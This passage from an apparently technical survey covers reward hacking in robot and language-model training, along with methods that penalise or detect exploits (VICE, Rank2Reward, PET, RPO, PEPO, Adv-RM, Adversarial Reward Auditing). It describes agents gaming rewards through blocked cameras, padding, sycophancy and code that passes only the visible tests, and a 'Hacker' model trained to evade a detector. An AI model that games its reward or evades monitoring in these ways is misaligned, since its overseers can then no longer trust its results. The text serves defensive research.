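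The questions were tested with both an ordinary classifier and VICE, and the answers affect the two differently. With an ordinary classifier, a "no" adds a new negative and can expose an exploit. With VICE, a "no" changes nothing because the state is already a negative, but a "yes" adds the state to the positives. This helps keep the robot's real successes from being treated as failures, and can teach the classifier to recognize a successful state that no photograph showed, such as the mug on the lower shelf. The same frame also stays among the negatives, so the "yes" only partly offsets the wrong label.

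The combination, VICE-RAQ, learned three tasks on a real robot arm from camera images alone, using 80 photographs of successful outcomes per task and between 90 minutes and 4 hours of practice. The table shows each trained policy's success rate over 10 trials, as a percentage.

| Task | Questions asked | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
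| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The user labelled fewer than 1 in 200 of the states the robot visited. The book task shows most clearly why extra positive examples help, because any of several free slots on the shelf counted as a success. VICE alone succeeded at this task only some of the time.

Simulated tests, with 10 success images and five runs per method, gave similar results. VICE-RAQ opened a cabinet door in nearly every trial. VICE alone and questions alone each succeeded in only some runs, and the fixed classifier failed in almost every run. On the mug-pushing task, VICE succeeded in every run without the questions.

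### Keeping the classifier from memorising

A large network can memorise a set of only 80 photographs. It would then score those exact images high and everything else low, including a new frame of a mug standing correctly in the rack. The ideal classifier would give that frame at least 0.5.

One remedy is to limit training. Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates after every 1,000 steps of practice, and 10 worked well in nearly every case. Another is mixup, which blends two training images and their labels:

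$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image that is 70 percent success photograph and 30 percent robot frame gets the label 0.7. The classifier's output then changes gradually between the two kinds of image, which gives the robot some guidance toward the goal. An ideal classifier would give no guidance, because it outputs 0 for every visited state missing from the success examples, however close that state is to success.

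Mixup helped greatly in the simulated door and picking tasks but made pushing slightly worse. It also applies equally to real successes and exploits, so a smoother classifier may give more reward to frames that only resemble success.

### Rank2Reward: a ranking joined to a classifier

Videos contain more information than photographs of the result, since they show the steps in between. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use them to train two models. The first learns from pairs of frames from the same successful video, with the later frame as the preferred one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with time in place of human choices. Its score $u(s)$ becomes a measure of progress between 0 and 1:

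$$p_{\text{rank}}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}$$

The ranking model is trained only on successful videos, so it can give high scores to states that appear in none of them. Yang and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional maze with two walls, using 20 demonstrations. The ranking rose along the demonstrated route, but it was also high in parts of the maze that no demonstration visited, and moving towards higher ranks did not always lead to the goal.

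The second model is a classifier that separates video frames from the robot's own states. Yang and colleagues start from an objective that rewards progress and penalises the KL divergence between the robot's states and the expert's. That penalty contains the ratio $p_{\text{expert}}(s)/p_{\text{policy}}(s)$, which is hard to compute directly. For an ideal classifier, however, the ratio equals $D/(1-D)$, so the reward becomes

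$$r(s) = \log p_{\text{rank}}(s) + \alpha\big(\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))\big)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, and for a blocked camera the ranking model outputs 0.95 and the classifier outputs 0.01. The reward is $-0.05 - 4.60 = -4.65$. A mug halfway to the rack, with a rank of 0.75 and a classifier output of 0.5, gets a reward of $-0.29$.

This formula also fixes the shrinking reward. When the robot's states match the expert's, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the second term is zero, but the ranking still gives a higher reward when the mug is in the rack than when it is halfway there. The classifier also discourages hovering. If the expert's videos show the mug above the rack in 1 percent of frames and the robot keeps it there for 40 percent of its time, the second term is $\log(1/40) = -3.7$.

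Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward on a real robot arm with GAIL, an earlier imitation method whose reward comes from the classifier alone. Both learned the two easiest tasks, reaching and pushing. Rank2Reward ended 0.31 cm from the target in reaching and 0 cm in pushing, compared with 0.43 cm and 1.26 cm for GAIL. Only Rank2Reward learned to push around an obstacle, open a drawer and draw. When sweeping objects off a table, GAIL left 60 percent of them behind and Rank2Reward left none.

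Both methods have a classifier, so this comparison shows the benefit of the ranking. The evidence that the classifier helps is less direct. In the maze, the classifier learned to give low scores to places outside the demonstrations, and the combined reward no longer had the false peaks.

In simulation, Rank2Reward did clearly better than every alternative on four of eight tabletop tasks. On pushing and door opening, a method that matches the robot's run to a demonstration did noticeably better. Yang and colleagues add that the classifier is sensitive to background changes, and that training a policy and a classifier against each other can be unstable. A background change makes old videos easy to tell from new robot frames, so the classifier may use it and penalise good behaviour.

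### PROGRESSOR: shrinking the estimate

PROGRESSOR, the progress model by Ayalew and colleagues, uses one network for both jobs. It takes the first frame, the current frame and the goal frame, and outputs a normal distribution for progress, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On expert videos, the label is the current frame's position between the other two. The reward is

$$r = m - 0.4\,H$$

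where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ doubles, the reward drops by 0.28, so the model already discourages states where its estimate is uncertain.

On the robot's own runs, training moves the model's estimate $m$ towards $\beta m$, with $\beta = 0.9$. Ayalew and colleagues call this push-back. If the robot blocks its camera and the model scores that frame 0.9, the next target is 0.81. If each update reaches its target, the following target is 0.73, and the estimate falls below 0.1 after 21 updates. Unlike the plain contrastive penalty, push-back cannot make a positive score negative.

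For states that also occur in the expert videos, the two kinds of training reach a balance. Let $y$ be the expert label and $k$ the number of times more common the state is in the robot's runs than in the videos. If each state has its own estimate and the batches are of equal size, the balance is

$$m = \frac{y}{1+(1-\beta)k}$$

With $\beta = 0$, every robot state would have a target of zero, and for $y = 1$ the formula becomes $1/(1+k)$, which is the ideal classifier's output. The choice of 0.9 makes the correction much milder:

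| Frequency in the robot's runs compared with the examples | Ideal classifier | Push-back, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 times higher | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Absent from the examples | 0 | falls to 0 |

A rare good route therefore keeps more of its score. So does an exploit that resembles something in the expert videos.

Across six simulated tabletop tasks with five runs each, push-back improved results most on opening a door and hammering. In the reaching task, the robot succeeded after 10 percent of the training steps, but its return then declined. The decline was weaker without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that had become close to the expert's, a problem that follows from the formula. They suggest varying $\beta$ during training but did not test this. They compared values of $\beta$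 only on the hammer task, with a single random seed, and 0.9 did best.

The PROGRESSOR paper also reports that TCN, a reward trained only on expert videos, failed in every task, and attributes this to TCN not being updated on the robot's own states. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PROGRESSOR without push-back is not updated on those states either and still beat every other method on two tasks.

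In PROGRESSOR's real-robot experiments, the robot learned from 40 recorded demonstrations per task, half of them failures, and a frozen PROGRESSOR model gave more weight to the better moments. The resulting policies beat those weighted by two other video models on all four tasks. This shows that the progress estimates can distinguish good recordings from bad ones. But the experiments don't test push-back, because the policy learned only from recordings and couldn't seek out states where the estimates were wrongly high.

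### ProgAgent: an uncertain prior

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, apply a similar progress model to a robot that learns several tasks in sequence. On the robot's own runs, training pulls the estimate towards a fixed normal distribution with mean zero and a large standard deviation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2)\big)$$

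This prior represents low progress and low confidence. Its target is always the same, while PROGRESSOR's push-back sets a new target each time. The pull on the mean is $\lambda m/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2$, so doubling the prior's standard deviation cuts the pull to a quarter. A very uncertain prior therefore does little to lower an exploit's estimate unless developers also increase $\lambda$. In PROGRESSOR, the added uncertainty would at least lower the reward, but ProgAgent's reward uses only the mean.

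That reward is the change in estimated progress, $\gamma m_t - m_{t-1}$. Tan and colleagues argue that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem they cite covers a bonus added to a task reward, and ProgAgent trains on the bonus alone. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to $\gamma^T m_T - m_0$, so only the estimates for the first and last frames affect the total. Hovering earns nothing extra, but a robot that ends every episode with a blocked camera can earn as much as one that finishes the task if the model overestimates progress in that frame.

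The table shows success rates in three simulated tasks, in percent. The online agent is an earlier method designed for learning tasks in sequence.

| Method | Press button | Open door | Close window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgAgent | 98.8 | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| Online agent | 98.5 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
| GAIL | 48.9 | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rank2Reward | 43.1 | 54.8 | 61.7 |

ProgAgent appears to have a large lead over Rank2Reward, but some of it may come from components that keep ProgAgent from forgetting earlier tasks, which Rank2Reward lacks. ProgAgent leads the online agent by 0.3 to 4.2 points. GAIL beats Rank2Reward on all three tasks here, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found.

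An ablation on the window task is more informative. Removing the pull towards the prior substantially lowered both the final success rate and the average over all tasks. The paper's abstract reports trials on real robots, but all its experiments are simulated, and it lists transfer to physical robots as an open challenge among its limitations.

### Too few recorded failures

Training a new reward against the robot's states for every task takes time, so developers increasingly want one general model that scores any robot video against a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on recordings from RoboArena, a project where people compare robot policies on real tasks. ReWind trains on successful runs and artificially altered versions of them, and gives the altered versions a score of zero. GVL asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to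 judge the frames. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further on progress labels.

The test measured how often each model ranked two runs of the same task in the same order as a human evaluator. Guessing would match the evaluator 50 percent of the time. The models' rankings matched people's in 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and in 52 to 62 percent for using tools.

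Individual videos show the models rewarding flawed attempts too highly. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. The models apparently respond to the signs of progress in both videos and give too little weight to the mistakes.

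Tian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of recorded failures. Bad text is easy to produce, but a robot failure takes time and can break something, and robotics datasets often filter failures out. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove this explanation, because using a tool is also harder to judge from video than picking up a cup. GVL provides better evidence because it can take examples in its prompt without retraining. Adding videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to people's and reduced harmful false positives.

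The three models made these errors on recordings of robots that had not trained on their scores. Training a robot on the scores would reward it for finding such errors.

Two other projects from 2026 try to supply the missing examples of failure. Robometer takes its progress labels from successful runs and uses failed runs in comparisons between whole runs. *RoboReward* creates negative examples from successful recordings by pairing a video with the wrong instruction or cutting it short.

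Relabelling easily produces many negatives. A video of a mug going into the rack, relabelled "put the mug in the bin", trains the model to check the instruction. But the robot in the video didn't collide with anything or spill anything, so the video can't show the model what those failures look like. Tian and colleagues object to ReWind's altered runs for the same reason. They say these runs cannot faithfully represent the failures of a robot that reacts to its own mistakes.

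Real failures cover more cases, and they avoid VICE's problem of labelling real successes as failures because someone has judged each run. But developers collect them before the new robot starts training, so a robot that discovers a new exploit will keep earning reward for it until developers add its own runs to the data.

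## Penalised reward models for language models

When the agent is a language model, the state is a prompt together with an answer, and an exploit is an answer that the reward model rates far above its worth. The reward comes once, at the end of the answer, so there is no Bellman update to spread an error from one state to the next. Negatives are also easier to collect, because a language model only has to write another answer, whereas a robot has to practise for hours to show which states it would exploit.

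### Why the penalty compares two answers

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, human choices determine how far apart the scores of two answers should be, but not how high either score is.

Suppose a reward model gives a plain summary of a long post 1 point and a padded one 4, and the agent has learned to pad. If the penalty is just the agent's average score, training can lower it by subtracting 10 from the score of every answer to this prompt. The fit to human choices stays the same, but the padded summary still scores 3 points higher. If the penalty is instead the average score of the agent's answers minus that of some reference answers, subtracting 10 from both doesn't change it, so training has to bring the two scores closer together.

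For this reason, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average score of a baseline policy. The reference answers are the positives, and usually come from people or from a model that has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet trained on any reward.

### PET: lowering the agent's lead

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, turn this into a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It looks for the reward model $r$ that solves

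$$\min_r \max_\pi \;\big(V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to answers from policy $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on human preferences. A larger $\beta$ means less pessimism, so $1/\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ in the earlier penalties.

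Taken literally, the inner maximum would require training a new language model after every change to the reward model. PET uses best-of-$n$ sampling instead. Among all policies that draw $n$ answers from the same base model and keep one, the policy that keeps the answer with the highest score under $r$ obviously does best by $r$, so no separate training is necessary. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

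1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 answers from the base model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Draw one answer from the reference policy.
3. Change the reward model a little, to lower the score of the kept answer, raise that of the reference answer and fit a batch of human preferences.

How strongly the preferences resist the penalty depends on how many there are. Suppose people prefer answer $A$ to the reference answer $B$ with probability $p$, this comparison makes up a share $q$ of the data, and the agent gives $A$ a share $m$ of the time and otherwise gives $B$. If each answer has its own score, setting the derivative to zero gives the preference probability in the trained model:

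$$P(A \succ B) = p - \frac{m}{\beta q}$$

Xu and colleagues use $\beta = 10$. If $p$ is 80 percent and $m$ equals $q$, the trained model predicts 70 percent, so $A$ still leads, but by less. If the agent gives $A$ three times as often as it appears in the data, the prediction falls to 50 percent, and $A$ only ties with an answer that people like less, which is the same problem as with the rare good route.

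If no comparison covers an exploit, nothing counteracts the penalty lowering its score. But unlike the blocked camera's score, it doesn't fall forever, because best-of-64 stops selecting the exploit once another answer scores higher.

### Is the KL penalty still necessary?

The usual protection against overoptimisation is a KL penalty, which keeps the agent's answers close to those of the reference policy. Xu and colleagues claim that a PET reward model makes this penalty unnecessary.

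The main test was to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and reward model were both language models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it chose the policy's summary after reinforcement learning, and how far the policy had moved from the reference policy.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence |
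|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the agent trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the agent trained on the PET model did slightly better than with the penalty. This is good evidence that PET removed the exploits this agent would otherwise have found. The PET model fitted the human preferences about as well as the ordinary one, so the preference loss alone would not have shown which was safe to optimise.

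The gain in quality is much less certain. PET without a KL penalty beat the ordinary method with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries to the ordinary method's 57 percent of the time, but split evenly between PET and direct preference optimisation, a simpler method described below.

A second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The language model that had produced the preference labels also scored the results, so the true objective was known exactly. PET reached 98.3 percent positive in its better run, and direct preference optimisation, a simpler method, reached 95.0. But PET's two runs averaged 96.1, so its other run must have scored about 93.9, lower than either run of direct preference optimisation.

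The theory doesn't cover the surprising part of the claim either. It guarantees that best-of-$n$ on the PET model does about as well as best-of-$n$ on any other reward model, provided that the data cover the answers the other model would select and that the true reward is among the models PET could have learned. Best-of-64 moves at most about 3.2 units of KL divergence from its base model, while the agent without a KL penalty moved 114 from the reference, so PET trained the reward model against a far weaker search than the agent later applied. The reward model's success against that agent is encouraging, but the experiments used small models trained for a single epoch, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether longer training would have found new exploits. Only a language model judged the summaries, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences.

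PET also raised the win rate of best-of-$n$ sampling, from 32.0 to 39.2 percent at $n = 64$. Reduced overoptimisation probably doesn't explain that gain, because the win rate with the ordinary reward model was still rising as $n$ grew from 16 to 128.

### How the penalty becomes imitation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the policy that maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy (this $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and has nothing to do with PET's):

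$$\pi_r(a|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly.

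Liu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, to show what can go wrong. The data contain a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, so giving $b$ probability zero minimises the loss, however the remaining probability is split between $a$ and $c$. A model that answers $a$ half the time and $c$ the other half therefore has the lowest possible loss.

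Their remedy starts from nearly the same problem as PET, with an added KL penalty for the policy:

$$\min_r \max_\pi \;\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

where $\eta$ is the weight of the pessimism and "base" stands for the trusted baseline answers. The KL term makes the inner maximum easy to solve, because the best policy is $\pi_r$ from the formula above. Inserting it turns the first part into

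$$\eta\Big(\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]\Big)$$

averaged over prompts. This is the log-sum-exp penalty of conservative Q-learning, with the sum weighted by the reference policy. The logarithm is just $\log Z(x)$, so when we also replace $r$ by its expression in terms of $\pi_r$, the two copies of $\log Z(x)$ cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

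$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi(a|x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating example answers. Some developers had already added such a term to preference training because it seemed to help, and the derivation shows why it acts as a contrastive penalty. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline. In the example, RPO assigns probability 1 to $a$. It would do the same if $c$ were the best answer, since $c$ does not appear in the data.

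RPO's shortfall compared with any policy the data cover well provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the set of candidates is well behaved enough to swap the minimum and maximum. The constants in the bound are so large that, with rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, it exceeds 50, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem therefore supports the form of the loss but is little help in predicting the results of a real training run.

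Liu and colleagues report that RPO consistently beat DPO when they trained two series of chat models, including on two public benchmarks judged by a language model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, RPO did worse than DPO, winning 34.0 percent of comparisons with human summaries to DPO's 38.8 percent and scoring slightly lower on the film reviews. Those tests used a much smaller model, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

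### Pessimism when the source of the data is unknown

RPO's guarantee requires baseline answers from a distribution that the data cover. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that meeting this requirement often means knowing the distribution that generated the data. The answers in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, come from a mixture of language models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders can't look up the probability that GPT-4 would have given a particular answer.

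Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains one DPO-style model on each. To save memory, the models share most of their weights. When the system answers a prompt, it gives each answer a probability in proportion to the lowest that any of the models gives it. (A correction factor for each prompt is left out here.)

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | PEPO |
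|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Answer C might be an exploit that only the first model learned to give a high probability. PEPO nearly removes it, although nobody labelled it and no training step lowered its score. But if both parts of the data favour padded answers, both models will learn to pad, and the lower of their two probabilities for a padded answer will still be high.

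Normalising these probabilities would require listing every possible answer, which is impossible. PEPO can instead draw an answer from one model and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives it, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. With the first model in the table, it would always accept A and B but accept C only one time in six. The more the models disagree, the more attempts this takes, so the larger experiments used a faster approximation that combines the models word by word.

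In these experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped considerably with every base model tested. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off once the data was split into two or three parts. Splitting the data further made some results worse because each model then had too little to learn from. Stopping DPO at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons didn't solve the problem, because that checkpoint didn't produce the best answers.

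Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with DPO plus an imitation term and with another pessimistic variant, $\chi^2$PO:

| Base model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Each method appears at its best epoch, so the table does not show any later decline. The curves over time are better evidence that PEPO resists overoptimisation.

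PEPO's guarantee holds for a finite set of prompts and answers, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for written text. The guarantee also covers only the exact sampling procedure, not the word-by-word approximation. Developers who use PEPO must run several models together and can't easily train them further as one model.

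### Adv-RM: searching for bad answers

PET lowers the score of any answer the agent favours, good or bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, try to find answers that are probably bad and train the reward model only on those. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, a target $R_1$ and a second opinion $R_2$. A language model trains by reinforcement learning to maximise

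$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as its answer $y$ scores above what an ordinary answer to prompt $x$ gets from $R_1$. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counts far more than an especially high one from the target.

They then keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an ordinary answer that the target rates above average, labelling the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

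In an ablation on a simulated task, the full search succeeded in 93 percent of attempts by a strict standard, and in 73 percent without the final filtering. It succeeded in 16 percent when both reward models had equal weight, and never without the requirement that the answer score above average under the target.

Adv-RM also found exploits in three large public reward models. One gave high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and the judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rates depended on who judged:

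| Reward model under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The sample is small, but the annotators' figures are the most trustworthy in the table. On the second reward model, Llama 405B found barely a third as many successful attacks as the annotators did, possibly because the exploits worked on it too.

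This matters for the rest of the study, which had no human judges. Agents trained on Adv-RM's reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as agents trained on ordinary ones, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The judges were the two language models and Llama-Nemotron 70B, the reward model that had been found to reward nonsense. Llama-Nemotron also supplied the gold scores in the simulated experiments. The longer stable training is convincing because it appears in all the judges' scores, but none of the judges would reliably detect an exploit that works on them as well as on the agent's reward model.

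Using a second reward model gives Adv-RM a clear advantage over PET, because it doesn't lower the score of a good but unusual answer when both models give it a high score. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between the models barely correlates with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but has a strong negative correlation with the quality of the extreme answers from their search (−0.70). They therefore use disagreement only to find training examples and don't subtract it from every reward.

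Adv-RM can't find an exploit that both models overrate. Its adversarial answers also resemble one another, and adding many more than 1,000 made the final agent worse. Two rounds brought the total to 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing: a detector beside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the Auditor. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a language model trained to get high scores from the reward model without being detected.

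The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and outputs the probability $A$ that the answer is genuine. Its positive examples are answers that people preferred. Its negative examples are answers from the Hacker that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer does. The two models take turns, and a store of old exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

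The Auditor's training includes a contrastive loss, but of the representational kind. It makes the internal representations of two exploits more alike and those of an exploit and a genuine answer less alike. This doesn't lower any reward. That happens in a second stage, when the Auditor is frozen and the actual agent trains on

$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor considers 89 percent likely to be genuine keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one at 21 percent keeps only 4 percent. Multiplying the reward assumes that its zero point is meaningful, which human preferences don't ensure. If an exploit at 21 percent had a score of −2, the gate would raise it to −0.09. Beigi and colleagues report scores of around 0.9 for high-scoring answers, so the gate works as intended there.

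The researchers tested three kinds of exploit on three language models: sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The Auditor reduced all three more than any alternative did, and the agents were about as useful as with ordinary training, or more so. With Llama-3.1, 57 percent of the code gamed the tests after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 36 percent with Adv-RM and 18 percent with the Auditor. The figure was 32 percent when the researchers instead retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, so the Auditor's benefit went beyond supplying better examples.

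Removing the contrastive loss raised the share of gamed code from 18 to 26 percent. Using only the contrastive loss raised it to 35 percent, because that loss separates the two groups but does not produce a reliable probability for the gate.

The sycophancy test has known correct answers, and hidden tests check whether the code works, so neither result depends on a judge's opinion. However, GPT-4 decided which code counted as gamed. In a separate check, GPT-4 gave 500 genuine answers an average score of 0.78 and 500 exploits an average of 0.34, which suggests it is a useful but imperfect judge. The Auditor separated the same groups better, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21, but the genuine answers came from the same collection as its positive examples, so the Auditor may partly have recognised a familiar style.

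Beigi and colleagues also checked the positives against task-specific measures, such as whether an answer is correct. If people in the dataset preferred flattery, this check adds information that no penalty could recover from their choices alone. Developers can only run this check where they have such a measure.

Because the Auditor is frozen, it never trains on the agent's newest exploits as negatives. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate opponent can withstand an agent that isn't trying to evade it. This is plausible for exploits like those the Hacker found. But an Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected gamed code little better than chance, so an agent that found a new kind of exploit late in training might well keep its reward.

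## Limiting the agent or measuring uncertainty instead

A contrastive penalty retrains the score on samples from the agent. Developers can also leave the score unchanged and restrict how far the agent can go to pursue it, deduct points where the score is uncertain, or keep misleading experience out of the training data. These methods avoid some of the penalty's drawbacks, but most also discourage good behaviour that is rare in the data.

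### The KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the usual restriction for language models, the agent maximises its expected score minus

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strictness and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. This is much cheaper than a contrastive penalty. It takes one extra pass through the reference model per answer, and the reward model stays as it is. In the PET experiments it was enough to prevent the collapse of an agent with an ordinary reward model.

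A KL penalty works less well against exploits with very high scores. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight, and then rescales. DPO is based on the same formula. Suppose the reference model writes an exploit once in a million answers, and the reward model scores it 20 points above everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 485 million, and the trained model gives the exploit 99.8 percent of the time. If the lead is only 10 points, the share is 2 percent. Doubling $\beta$ also brings the 20-point exploit down to 2 percent, but it weakens the preference for good answers. An answer that deserves a 2-point lead then becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, instead of 7.4 times.

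The KL penalty also compares only actions, not the states they lead to. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated diabetes patient, with a proxy reward that prioritizes saving money on insulin. The agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The penalty stays small because the reference policy might well have chosen each dose, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

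### Limiting the states an agent visits

*Correlated Proxies* therefore limits the agent's whole distribution of states and actions. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a sensible proxy reward. The paper calls a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the states and actions of the reference policy. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in states that the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for a correlated proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

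Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the agent's time spent on a state and action, and $d(s,a)$ the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,d) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu(s,a)-d(s,a))^2}{d(s,a)}$$

Let $J$ be the average reward per step (with later steps discounted), and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{J_{R^*}(\pi)-J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{R^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,d)}\right)$$

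Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. When the agent's distribution moves from $d$ to $\mu$, the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If we subtract the most this error could add to the proxy, any remaining gain must come from the true reward.

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8, the reference policy blocks the camera 1 percent of the time, and the agent blocks it 50 percent of the time. Then $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 4.9, and the subtracted term is 0.6 times that, or about 3. The proxy return has to rise by more than 3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the reference policy blocks the camera only once in 10,000 frames, the proxy return has to rise by about 30 standard deviations.

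The theorem requires that the agent never go anywhere the reference policy never goes, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. It also doesn't guarantee that an improvement exists. But the paper proves that almost no limit on actions alone can give a bound of this kind.

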